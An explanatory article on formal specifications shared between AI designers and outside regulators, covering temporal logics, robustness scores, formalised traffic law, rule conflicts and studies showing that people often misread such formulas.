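# Formal specifications shared between AI designers and outside regulators

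## What a shared formal specification is

A formal specification is a statement of required behaviour in a language with a mathematically defined grammar and meaning. A computer can check a record of what a system did against the specification to determine whether the system complied. Engineers have long used formal specifications to check hardware and software, and the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed one of the main languages for them, linear temporal logic, in 1977. Researchers have since applied the method to AI systems, including cases where a system's designers and an outside regulator would use the same specification.

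The designer is whoever builds, trains or can change the AI system. The regulator is an outside body that sets or checks safety requirements, along with any auditors and test bodies acting for it. Regulators often face a black-box system, which they can judge only by its inputs and outputs. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines a black box as a function whose output at each step depends on the new input and all earlier inputs and outputs. An auditor may have that entire history and still know nothing about the source code, internal weights or architecture.

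### What passes between designer and regulator

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) sets out the exchange step by step and tests it on a racing game and a small wheeled robot. The exchange begins with a rule in ordinary language, such as that a car must stay below 90 kph. Someone on the regulator's side translates the rule into a formula. The system then runs many times, and each run produces a trace, which is a record of the system's states or actions at each step, such as its speed, heading and road surface. A program checks every trace against every formula and reports whether the rule was met or violated, and by how much. The regulator combines these numbers, giving more weight to the more important rules, and sends the designer the scores with a recommendation, such as to improve the system on one rule or to investigate a rare but severe failure.

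Only the designer can then change the system. The racing car had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, so the designer changed the reward to penalize speeding and long spells off the track more heavily. The retrained car produces new traces, and the round starts again.

Translating a rule into a formula can introduce problems before any test is run. In *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026) use the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", which yields two formulas. In the first, the robot has to avoid A only if it goes to C. In the second, it has to avoid A wherever it goes. A robot that crosses A on its way to B therefore passes under the first formula and fails under the second. Both formulas are exact, but the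 English sentence gives no way to choose between them. Sakano and colleagues list ambiguous translation by human regulators among the limitations of their method.

The verdicts also cover less when the system is a black box. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes full verification as covering all the executions a system could produce, which requires a mathematical model of the system. A regulator that has only traces can judge the runs it has seen and make statistical inferences about the rest. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that after n independent trials without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. After a hundred clean runs, the rate could therefore still be roughly one in 33, and it takes 2,995 clean runs to show that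 the rate is no higher than one in a thousand. The count applies to only one version of the system, so it has to restart after retraining.

### Who controls the meaning

People use "shared" for arrangements that differ in who decides what the rule means. The designer and regulator may write the formula together, so that neither can change it alone. Or the regulator may write and publish it, leaving the designer to comply. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes such a scheme for neural networks in high-risk uses. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances to test, and the developer uses statistical testing to show that the system meets the limit. In the loosest arrangement, the formula is merely visible to both. Sakano and colleagues come close to this. Their regulator writes the formulas, and they recommend that designers also be able to see them and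 use them in training.

A designer who can only read a formula may learn that the car has 60 steps to return to the track, but has no say in that number even if 60 seems too few. Under joint drafting, the designer has a say and something close to a veto over stricter rules. Tan's framework for engineering workflows can help track these powers. Each approved formula carries a declared scope, a version number and a record of who approved it. Whoever may issue the next version controls what the formula means, and engineers must repeat every check that depends on the formula after any change.

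Some of a formal specification's meaning lies outside its formula. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that must always greet the customer warmly. Before a program can apply that rule, a procedure they call a labelling function has to decide from the transcript whether a greeting was warm. A regulator and a designer who use the same formula but label transcripts differently will reach different verdicts.

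### Linear temporal logic and signal temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to the ordinary logical words "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". In linear temporal logic (LTL) the basic statements are facts that are either true or false, such as "the light is red", and time is a sequence of steps. Three operators do most of the work:

- Always (written □ or G): the condition holds at every step.
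- Eventually (written ◇ or F): the condition holds at some step, now or later.
- Until (written U): the first condition holds at every step up to the one where the second becomes true, and the second does become true.

"Always stop at red lights" becomes □(red light → stop), where the arrow means "if … then". Operators can also be nested, as in □(invoice received → ◇ invoice paid), which requires a payment at some point after every invoice. This LTL formula sets no deadline, so a firm that pays months later has complied. If an auditor's log ends before the payment, the auditor can't pass or fail the firm, so Alamdari and colleagues allow a third verdict, that the system has neither violated nor satisfied the rule yet.

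"Until" is stricter in the logic than in English. Suppose a shop must not ship a product until after payment is confirmed. If the customer never pays and the shop never ships, an English speaker would say the shop has kept the rule. But the formula (not shipped) U (paid) is false, because U requires that payment eventually arrive. Logicians have a separate operator, "weak until", for the English sense, and a translator has to know which of the two the regulator wants.

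Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the true-or-false facts with measured quantities and numerical thresholds, and attaches time windows to the operators. "Always" means at every moment in the window, "eventually" means at some moment in it, and "until" means that the second condition comes true within the window and the first holds up to that moment. One of Sakano and colleagues' racing rules uses "until" to say that once the car's turning rate exceeds 1, the car must not accelerate until the rate has fallen below 0.04.

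### Robustness, worked by hand

A pass-or-fail verdict is the same for a car that exceeds the limit by 1 kph and one that exceeds it by 40. STL therefore also has a measure called robustness, a number that is positive if the trace satisfies the formula, negative if it violates it, and further from zero the wider the margin. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the margin for a single comparison as the limit minus the measured value for an upper limit, and the value minus the limit for a lower limit. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the window, since one bad moment breaks the rule, while "eventually" takes the largest, since one good moment is enough.

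The speed rule in STL is

G (speed < 90)

Suppose a trace records speeds of 80, 86, 93 and 88. The margins are 10, 4, −3 and 2. The robustness of the trace is the smallest margin, −3, which means the car broke the rule and was 3 kph over the limit at its worst moment. If the third reading had been 89, its margin would have been 1, and so would the robustness of the trace.

The number does not reflect how long a violation lasts, because it is the minimum margin, so a car that drives at 93 for the whole race also scores −3. Scores for different rules also have no common scale, as Sakano and colleagues warn, so −3 may be trivial on the speed rule and serious on another. Conventions for a score of zero differ too. A car at exactly 90 has a margin of 0 and has broken a rule that requires it to stay below 90, yet Sakano and colleagues class a robustness of zero as satisfaction at the boundary.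 Fushimi and colleagues count a comparison as true only when its margin is above zero. Until the parties agree on a convention, two checking programs could give opposite verdicts on the same trace and formula.

Robustness describes a single trace. The simplest summary of a batch is the satisfaction rate, the share of its traces that meet the formula. If 70 out of 100 runs stay under the limit, the satisfaction rate is 70 per cent.

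The other rule is that a car which leaves the track must return within 60 steps:

G (off track → F≤60 on track)

Here F≤60 means "at some step from now to 60 steps from now". If a car leaves the track at step 200, it passes if it returns by step 260. A return at step 245 therefore passes, and a return at step 275 fails. Because the formula begins with "always", the program repeats this test at every step the car spends off the track. The car that returns at step 275 fails the test at each step from 200 to 214, but passes it from step 215 onwards because the return is then at most 60 steps away. If the recording had stopped at step 230 with the car still off the track, the trace would not show whether the car passed or failed, because it would still have had 30 steps to return.

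### Meeting the rule and having the right rule

The worked example covers only verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification expresses what people want. The software engineer Barry Boehm's two questions, repeated in *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), are whether we are building the product right (verification) and whether we are building the right product (validation). The glossary that Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) compiled from engineering standards in *Software is Infrastructure* similarly distinguishes meeting stated requirements from meeting users' expectations.

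A car can satisfy the track rule while defeating its purpose. If it repeatedly spends 60 steps on the grass and then one step on the track, every excursion ends within the window, so the car satisfies the formula for the whole race while spending almost all of it off the track. A verification tool would find no violation, and only a person who considers what the rule was for will see the mistake. Once someone has seen it, it is easy to fix. Sakano and colleagues' rule on sharp turns, written for their wheeled robot, requires the robot to slow its turning within 50 steps and then keep it slow for at least 5. A similar clause would make the racing car stay on the track after it returns.

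Tan describes two gaps. The first is between the formula and the program that checks it, and a mathematical proof can sometimes close it. The second is between the original requirement and the formula. When the requirement is in ordinary language, proof cannot in general close this gap, and people have to rely on review, test cases and authorised judgement. Tan says the translation can fail because the regulation is ambiguous, the translator leaves out a convention that everyone in the trade takes for granted, someone copies a threshold wrongly, or the formula covers less than the rule did. A cryptographic proof of compliance does not close the second gap either. According to *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), a certificate can prove that an AI agent's action met the encoded condition, but not that the condition reflects what safety or the law requires.

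Two readers can agree on what a formula means even when the formula is wrong. Disagreement can also cause serious harm. Bernardi and colleagues describe a failure in British breast-cancer screening, discovered in 2018, in which women missed their last routine invitation. By one estimate, the error may have shortened the lives of between 135 and 270 of them. The final report traced it to a mismatch between how the national service specifications expressed age and how the IT system defined it. A formula with one definition of age, binding on both, is the natural remedy for that kind of error. But suppose a regulator's crash data support a speed limit of 80 kph and a clerk types 90. The regulator and the designer both read the formula as 90 and sign it, so they agree on the wrong limit. Tan states explicitly that approval of a formula is a recorded act and does not prove that the formula captures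 the requirement.

A designer and a regulator can also agree on a set of rules that cannot always be obeyed together. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues take two rules from Singapore's official driving handbooks. One advises drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and the other forbids them to cross a solid double white line. On a narrow road with a double white line, a car behind a badly parked vehicle must break one of these rules to get past. The designer and the regulator may fully understand both formulas and still not know what the car should do.

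### Two questions and four views

The value of a shared formal specification depends on whether it helps designers and regulators agree on what safe behaviour requires, and on whether it improves refinement (the repeated rounds of testing and correction) by producing safer systems or taking less time. It can do one without the other. A designer can raise a system's scores round after round while thinking the rule is misguided, and two parties who agree at once on a bad rule will quickly refine the system toward the wrong behaviour.

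Wongpiromsarn and colleagues hold that a formal text gives designers and regulators a single meaning, whereas ordinary rules can be read in several ways. They expect a precise specification to speed up development and give regulators an objective measure. A second view, based on studies of people reading temporal logic, is that readers often misunderstand formulas, so designers and regulators may still understand the same text differently. A third view is that people should agree on a plain-language restatement of the formula and leave the formula itself to machines. A fourth is that regulators should base their decision on the designer's safety arguments and the system's results in use rather than on formulas.

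## The view that one formal text gives both sides one meaning

Legislators write traffic rules for people, who use judgement where the wording is vague. A duty to take "reasonable care" can work without a numerical threshold because driving examiners apply their own reading of it and courts settle disputes afterwards. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" throughout the Highway Code would leave the rules ambiguous.

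A company that builds a self-driving car has to turn a rule such as "keep a safe distance" into a specific number. Suppose that, at a given speed, one company chooses 15 metres and another chooses 40. Both can claim in good faith to comply, and the regulator has no agreed measure for rejecting either claim. If the parties write the rule as a formula, they have to choose a reading before anyone builds the car. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes formal specifications as "uniquely readable" and suggests using them as contracts between customers, designers, developers and quality-assurance teams. The paper includes formulas for a self-parking car and for a machine that controls anaesthetic doses. One of the parking rules says that the car's vision system must not miss an object more than once in a set number of video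 frames, which is much easier to check than a demand for reliable vision.

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) argues that lawmakers keep traffic law vague because courts have to be able to decide cases with little evidence. An autonomous vehicle records the traffic around it and can supply the measurements that an exact rule needs.

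In Sakano and colleagues' scheme, a company could also keep its source code and training methods secret, because the regulator needs only traces to tell the designer which rule the system broke, when, and by how much. A figure such as crashes per million miles gives the designer much less information.

### From legal text to formula

Maierhofer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich turned German motorway law, such as the rule on following distance, into formulas in four steps.

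They start with the legal sources, which for this rule are section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation and an article of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic law. For other rules they also draw on court decisions and a legal commentary.

They then restate the rule in more exact ordinary language, which lawyers can assess without reading any logic. Section 4(1) covers both the distance between vehicles and when a driver may brake, so they split it into two rules. The first requires a car to stay far enough behind the vehicles ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if they suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and shortens the gap, the car has a fixed time to restore it.

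The third step is to replace words with measurements. One vehicle is "in front of" another if its rear bumper is further along the road than the other's front bumper. The safe distance is

v²/2a − u²/2b + vt

where v is the speed of the following car, a is its strongest braking and t is its reaction time, while u and b are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. The first two terms give the difference between the two braking distances, and the third is the distance the following car covers before it starts to brake. In their tests, Maierhofer and colleagues set a to 10 m/s², b to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s (108 kph), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11.1 metres.

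The last step is the temporal formula. Maierhofer and colleagues use metric temporal logic, which has time windows like STL but works with true-or-false facts like LTL. In simplified form, the rule is

G ((other vehicle ahead in same lane, and no cut-in begun in the last 3 seconds) → gap > safe distance)

A car following 8 metres behind another at 30 m/s breaks this rule unless the vehicle ahead has just cut in. An STL version of the rule would give a robustness of −3.1 metres. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of research on automated driving, lists this measure of the degree of compliance as an advantage of temporal logic.

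The same method works for words that seem hard to measure. German law forbids drivers to endanger others at a junction. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, count a car as endangering another if it makes the other brake, if it is still in the other's path less than a second before the other arrives, or if it enters less than half a second after the other has left. They define making the other brake as causing it to slow by at least 1 m/s² while it is no more than 15 metres behind.

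Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, separate the logic of a rule from its measurements. They first write the rule with terms such as "safe distance" left abstract, then define each term. They verify the result with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A regulator and a designer who worked this way could agree on the structure of a rule before arguing about its definitions.

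Researchers have formalised a fair amount of German traffic law in this way. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reported that nobody had yet produced a valid and consistent set of rules for even a restricted area of driving, and offered one for dual carriageways. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describe a larger project, in which researchers worked with a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company to formalise 111 motorway rules. They clarified the legal terms where they could and built a structured vocabulary from them before writing the formulas. They then programmed a selection of the rules and ran them on simulated traffic. The 2025 survey also covers attempts to extract formulas directly from legal texts.

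### The formulas tested on real traffic

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their motorway rules on several-second recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Most came from a collection that other researchers had filmed by drone over German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.93% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
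| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| Do not pass vehicles on their right | 99.17% |
| All tested rules together | 36.56% |

Every vehicle also scored as compliant with the rules on stopping, reversing and clearing a lane for emergency vehicles, but the recordings contained no violations of those rules. The scores therefore show that the formulas produced no false alarms, but the recordings could not test whether the formulas would detect a violation.

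The program reached a definite verdict on every vehicle, which is what supporters of a shared formula want. But either nearly two-thirds of the drivers broke the law within a few seconds, or the formulas are stricter than the law as police and courts apply it. Nobody compared the program's verdicts with a judge's, so it is unclear which is true. The reaction time of 0.3 seconds doesn't explain why so many drivers failed the distance rule, because a longer one would have required bigger gaps and no more drivers would have passed.

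The junction study, which covered more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users, has a clearer case of a formula that is stricter than ordinary practice. At a stop sign, the formula requires a car to stand still for three seconds with the stop line no more than a metre ahead. About 90 per cent of the vehicles at two recorded junctions complied, which Maierhofer and colleagues consider low because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign. Some of the vehicles that broke the rule rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it. A police officer might overlook a car that stopped slightly too far forward, but a designer who has the formula knows that this is a violation and can object to the one-metre limit or the three-second stop before training begins.

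### Finding contradictions before building anything

Once the rules are formulas, a program can check them against one another before any system exists. Suppose a town plans a driverless shuttle on a 1,200-metre loop. Its safety office sets a speed limit of 15 m/s, and its transport office wants every lap finished within 70 seconds:

G (speed ≤ 15)

F≤70 (distance ≥ 1,200)

At 15 m/s a lap takes 80 seconds. In 70 seconds the shuttle can cover at most 1,050 metres, so no shuttle can obey both rules on this loop. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that meet a set of constraints, would find none, but only if someone adds that the distance covered is the speed accumulated over time. The two formulas don't connect speed with distance, so without that addition the solver could pair a speed of 15 m/s with any distance and find no conflict.

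The town can allow 80 seconds, raise the limit to about 17.2 m/s, or settle on 16 m/s and 75 seconds, which is just enough. The solver can't determine which of these is safest. But without the check, the designer might have kept retraining the shuttle to meet an impossible deadline.

Many real conflicts arise only in certain places. In the Singapore example from Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, a car meets a badly parked vehicle beside a double white line. The rules do not conflict if the lane has room for two cars and the one-metre gap, which takes 4.6 metres for cars 1.8 metres wide. Even in a narrower lane, a car can obey both rules by waiting behind the parked vehicle forever, so a program would find a contradiction only if the specification also required the car to reach its destination.

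Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a method called synthesis that can handle such cases. The program looks for a strategy that meets the specification in every situation its model of the world allows, and returns either that strategy or evidence that none exists. They add that thinking through a design problem formally is often more useful than obtaining a guarantee about the finished system, because developers learn of clashing requirements while they can still change them.

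Sometimes an extra rule removes a conflict. A motorway driver must not brake abruptly, but must also obey a lower speed limit that comes into view. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore require a car to approach slowly enough to reach the new limit by braking gently. Where no such rule is available, the regulator and the designer can rank the rules, but they then have to agree on the ranking as well as the rules. The 2025 survey describes methods that relax lower-priority rules when a car cannot obey them all. It also covers earlier work in deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, which treats laws as duties that a driver may sometimes break with good reason.

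### Specification-driven engineering

In *製造業の現場と自動運転の未来を支えるソフトウェア技術*, a slide presentation on software for manufacturing and automated driving, Hasuo (2024) proposes using shared formal specifications throughout a product's life. He calls this specification-driven engineering and sums up its benefit as "No ambiguity, no dispute". Engineers agree on the formulas at the design stage, then use them to test the parts and the finished product and to check the product's behaviour after sale.

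His example is a rule for a gearbox. If the car is in first gear and the engine is turning faster than 3,500 revolutions per minute, the car must be in second gear within one second:

G (gear = 1 and rpm > 3500 → F≤1 gear = 2)

Engineers who agreed only on a "prompt" gear change might each have a different delay in mind. Hasuo also argues that specifications take little work to produce. A mathematical model of a machine can take months to build, whereas his specifications are between one and about 50 lines long.

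Hasuo gives two examples of time savings backed by published studies. Finding dangerous overtaking in driving records used to take tens of hours of inspection or custom programming, and now takes a formula of fewer than ten lines and a program that reads 100,000 events per second. Tuning a gas turbine took experts seven person-days, while an algorithm working from a formal specification found a better answer in three hours. Both are engineering tasks, so they don't show that a company and its regulator would agree any sooner. Hasuo also claims savings of up to 450 person-hours at other stages of development, but the slides give no source for them.

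Hasuo proposes "mathematical traffic laws" for public roads. A standards body would publish driving rules with proofs that a car that obeys them will not be responsible for a collision. The rules would build on responsibility-sensitive safety, a mathematical account of careful driving that researchers at Mobileye proposed in 2017. Carmakers would show that their cars comply before selling them, and insurers could charge less for compliant cars. After a collision, investigators would look for whoever had broken a rule.

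Hasuo accepts that most engineers can't yet work this way. He wants people to communicate directly in formulas eventually, but says they would have to learn the language first. For now he proposes a specification specialist, whom he compares to a lawyer. The specialist would talk to each party, write and revise the formulas, and explain them with the help of software that illustrates their meaning. The parties would then share a formula but rely on the specialist's explanation of it.

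### What the argument assumes

Designers and regulators have to agree on the numbers as well as the formula. In both Munich studies, the thresholds appear in a table of "user-defined" parameters. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds is reasonable for a computer, but a regulator thinking of human drivers might prefer one second. At 30 m/s, that change alone raises the safe distance from 11.1 metres to 32.1, so a car 20 metres behind another would pass with the shorter reaction time and fail with the longer one. The formula doesn't determine which reaction time to use, but a supporter of formal specifications could fairly answer that the dispute is now about a single number that everyone can see.

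The argument also applies only to rules that someone can formalise. Sogokon and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft project that formalised three passages from Britain's Rules of the Air, a document of about 15,000 words. They consider it impractical to formalise the whole document. They also know of no current way to express in logic the requirements that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do. A regulator would still have to interpret such rules case by case.

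Finally, the argument assumes that both sides understand the formula, which studies of readers call into question. In the motorway project, lawyers checked the plain-language version of each rule, and engineers then had to translate it into logic correctly. The published definition of unnecessary braking shows how easily this can go wrong. It has the form "if the car is slowing down, then …", followed by the conditions that make braking unnecessary. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Read literally, the definition counts every car that is not slowing down as braking unnecessarily, so almost every car on the motorway would break the rule. Since about 95 per cent of the vehicles passed, Maierhofer and colleagues' program almost certainly used a different definition from the one they printed. A regulator who built a checker from the printed formula would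 have failed nearly all the cars that their program passed.

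## The view that people misread formal specifications

A formula has one meaning, but a reader may still get it wrong. Ho Chit Siu of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse the precision of a formal language with people's ability to understand it. If he is right, a regulator and a designer could sign the same formula with different ideas of what it allows.

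Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, first looked at how often researchers had tested whether people can understand formal specifications. They searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with words such as "interpretable" and "explainable", and found 25 that claimed people could. Three of the 25 cited social science to support their method, but none tested whether anyone other than its own authors could interpret a formula. The field had been repeating the claim without evidence, though the claim could still be true.

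### Judging what a rule allows

Siu and colleagues then tested the claim on 62 adults. They recruited members of the public through a university volunteer pool and wrote to research groups in formal methods, the branch of computing that uses logic to specify and check systems.

Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. A case consisted of a starting position and a set of STL rules for the blue team. To win, a blue robot had to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding any red opponents, which did not move. Participants chose one of three answers: the rules were valid (every plan that obeyed them would win), no plan could obey them, or they allowed blue to lose. Everyone first learned the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Participants earned $5 plus $0.67 for each correct answer in the test.

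The average score was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Picking one of the three answers at random would have scored about 33 per cent. But half the cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

Unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores. Participants saw some of the rules as raw formulas, some as indented text with words in place of the symbols, and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text but did not score significantly better with it, so putting a formula into words may not be enough. The length and nesting of the rules made no significant difference either, but Siu told MIT News that no rule set was longer than a paragraph of text.

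The difficulty lies partly in the question, which is about every plan that the rules allow. Suppose the rules are

F≤20 (at flag)

G (distance to nearest opponent > 1)

Both rules allow the robot to reach the flag and stay there, in which case it never wins. A reader may miss this if they picture the robot avoiding its opponents, taking the flag and carrying it home, which also obeys both rules and does win. The reader has understood each formula correctly but overlooked that neither requires the robot to carry the flag home. The racing rule that let a car spend 60 steps on the grass for every step on the track has the same kind of flaw.

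### Accepting bad rules with confidence

Most of the errors were failures to notice that the rules allowed blue to lose. Participants made this mistake far more often than they avoided it, but they were right far more often than not when the rules were valid. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A regulator with the same bias would tend to approve rules that permit accidents.

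Siu and colleagues found the same bias when they reanalysed another team's data, in which students and researchers had judged whether particular traces satisfied LTL formulas. Participants had more trouble recognising that a trace broke a formula than that it satisfied one.

People who rated themselves as more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 is perfect). The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

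These results matter for Hasuo's proposal that a specialist should write the formulas and explain them to both parties. If specialists are as sure of their incorrect readings as of their correct ones, neither party can judge a reading by the specialist's confidence. However, thirteen people are too few to show how specialists in general would perform, and Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods rarely have to check rules by hand.

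### Drawing examples before deciding

Siu and other researchers at the laboratory then tried to raise the scores by making people work through examples. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues gave 55 adults a simpler game. The blue robot won if it reached a target within 30 steps and never came within one square of a red opponent. Participants judged ten sets of rules and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

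Two of the three groups had to draw paths for the robot before answering. Participants had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules to call the rules valid, or one losing path that obeyed them to call them invalid. In one of these groups, a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the rules. The other group drew without feedback, and a control group did not have to draw.

There were good reasons to expect drawing to help. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2014 review of 225 studies, which found that science and engineering students performed better and failed less often when they learned through activities of this kind. Drawing also suits the task, because a single losing path that obeys every rule proves the rules inadequate, so a participant can look for that one path instead of trying to imagine all of them. A participant who has misread a time limit may also notice the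 mistake when a program rejects a path that seemed to meet it.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

People who drew paths spent about twice as long on the task, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Hurley and colleagues left out four people who had been thinking aloud and eight who had given up, so each group had only about 15 people. With scores this spread out, groups of that size could reliably detect only a gap of about 15 points or more, so the experiment may have missed a smaller benefit from drawing.

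The drawings also give some idea of where people went wrong. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths broke the rules. Some missed a time limit by one step, and others ignored part of the rules. These people had misread the formulas or had not tried to follow them. But when the rules allowed a loss, people who wrongly called the rules valid were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed them. They had understood the rules well enough to follow them but had not found the losing path that also obeyed them.

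One participant found a better approach, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having a program find them. STL robustness would help with the second idea, because a program could use it to search for varied paths that only just satisfy the rules and show them to the person who has to approve the rules.

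Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, up from 45 per cent in the earlier experiment, but guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50. The affirmation bias did not reappear, since people did about equally well on valid and invalid rules. This may be because "valid" took three drawings and "invalid" only one, although that would not explain the result in the control group. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group. No later study appears to have repeated either experiment.

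### Common mistakes in reading and writing

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked the more basic question of whether people can say what a single formula means. The project began when two of the researchers heard a roboticist make a mistake while explaining LTL at a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it.

Greenman and colleagues gave short translation exercises to students on a logic course at a US university and to 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, most of whom worked on formal methods. The formulas described a panel of three coloured lights or, in the last round, a toy-like locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight.

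| Participants | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Everyone found writing formulas much harder than reading them. If a regulator's staff made mistakes as often as these researchers, and did so independently from one formula to the next, a specification of five formulas would be error-free only about one time in five. The researchers were answering an unpaid survey, though, and a team that could test its formulas on example traces ought to do better.

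Some errors came from the wording of the English sentences. Where a sentence used "will turn on" for the blue light, some students wrote a formula that required the light to be off first, which is a sensible reading but not the intended one. Greenman and colleagues put 18 of the 285 formulas from the 2021 students in this category.

Other mistakes came from the logic, many of them from "until". Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in the last round took U to mean weak until, which does not require the second event ever to happen. Two of the researchers made the same mistake. Some people wrongly assumed that the first condition has to stop when the second begins. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides on this research, gives the example of a robot whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination. An English speaker would expect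 the motor to switch off on arrival, but under the formula (motor on) U (at destination) it may keep running. A regulator who misread the formula this way could approve a robot whose motor never stops.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Consider a rule that a car must brake for obstacles, written as

obstacle → brake

Without G in front, the formula applies only to the first step of the trace. If there is no obstacle at that moment, the car passes no matter what it does afterwards. A regulator who made this mistake might see a 100 per cent satisfaction rate and have no reason to suspect that the program had checked only the first step of each trace.

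Specialists make such mistakes too. Several students tried to say that a red light stays on until it goes off, and wrote

G (red) U (not red)

This formula is wrong for its purpose, but it can be satisfied. A trace that begins with the red light off satisfies it, because "until" imposes no condition on earlier steps when there are none. Greenman and colleagues, who study misreadings, describe the formula as impossible to satisfy, so they seem to have misread it slightly too.

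### Earlier studies of the Z notation

People make similar errors in languages without operators for time. In the 1990s, Rick Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists trained in Z, a notation for specifying software in terms of sets and logical conditions. According to Siu and colleagues' summary of this work, the computer scientists often reasoned as people do in everyday conversation. They treated a rule as relevant to a case because both used the same terms, even where the rule did not apply. When a specification referred to things in the real world, they relied on what they knew about those things instead of what the text stated. A regulator who knows a great deal about driving could easily do the same when reading a formula about braking. Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training people had received.

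Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, obtained better results from 25 students near the end of a course on Z. The students answered 89 per cent of the questions on symbols correctly. They scored 83 per cent on a single "if … then" statement, but only 66 per cent when one such statement contained another, and 63 per cent on operations whose conditions did not cover every situation. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer took the results as a sign that the students knew Z well enough, while Siu and colleagues stress that the scores dropped once the questions involved more than recognising symbols. Both readings are fair, but a safety regulator needs to notice the situations that a rule does not cover, and the students did worst on questions about these.

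The choice of language can make some difference. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues asked 215 people to write compliance rules in LTL, in a language for monitoring streams of events, or with ready-made patterns for common requirements about the order and timing of events. The rules built from patterns were more often correct overall. A regulator could therefore avoid some errors by giving its staff a set of tested patterns, as long as the patterns cover the rules it needs.

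### Training and checking tools since 2025

Some of the researchers who catalogued these mistakes have built software to correct them. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that asks multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. If a learner leaves out "always", for example, the program shows a trace that exposes the mistake and then asks more questions of the same kind. After five wrong answers, it also explains the misconception the learner most probably has.

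By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of the tutor's questions and got 23 per cent of them wrong. The most common misconception, again about "always", accounted for 29 per cent of the wrong answers. Prasad and colleagues did not compare people who used the tutor with people who learned in other ways, so it is unclear how much the tutor improves understanding.

The same group has tried another approach, in which people do not have to read formulas. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* describes a tool called PICK. A language model proposes several formulas for an English requirement, and PICK generates traces that some of the formulas accept and others reject. The user says which traces are acceptable, and PICK discards formulas that don't match those answers, until one or none is left. In the motor example, a trace in which the robot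 arrives and its motor keeps running would separate the two readings of "until". Siu and colleagues had also recommended that future tools show example behaviours beside the rules and let people choose between several specifications, to counter the bias towards accepting whatever is in front of them.

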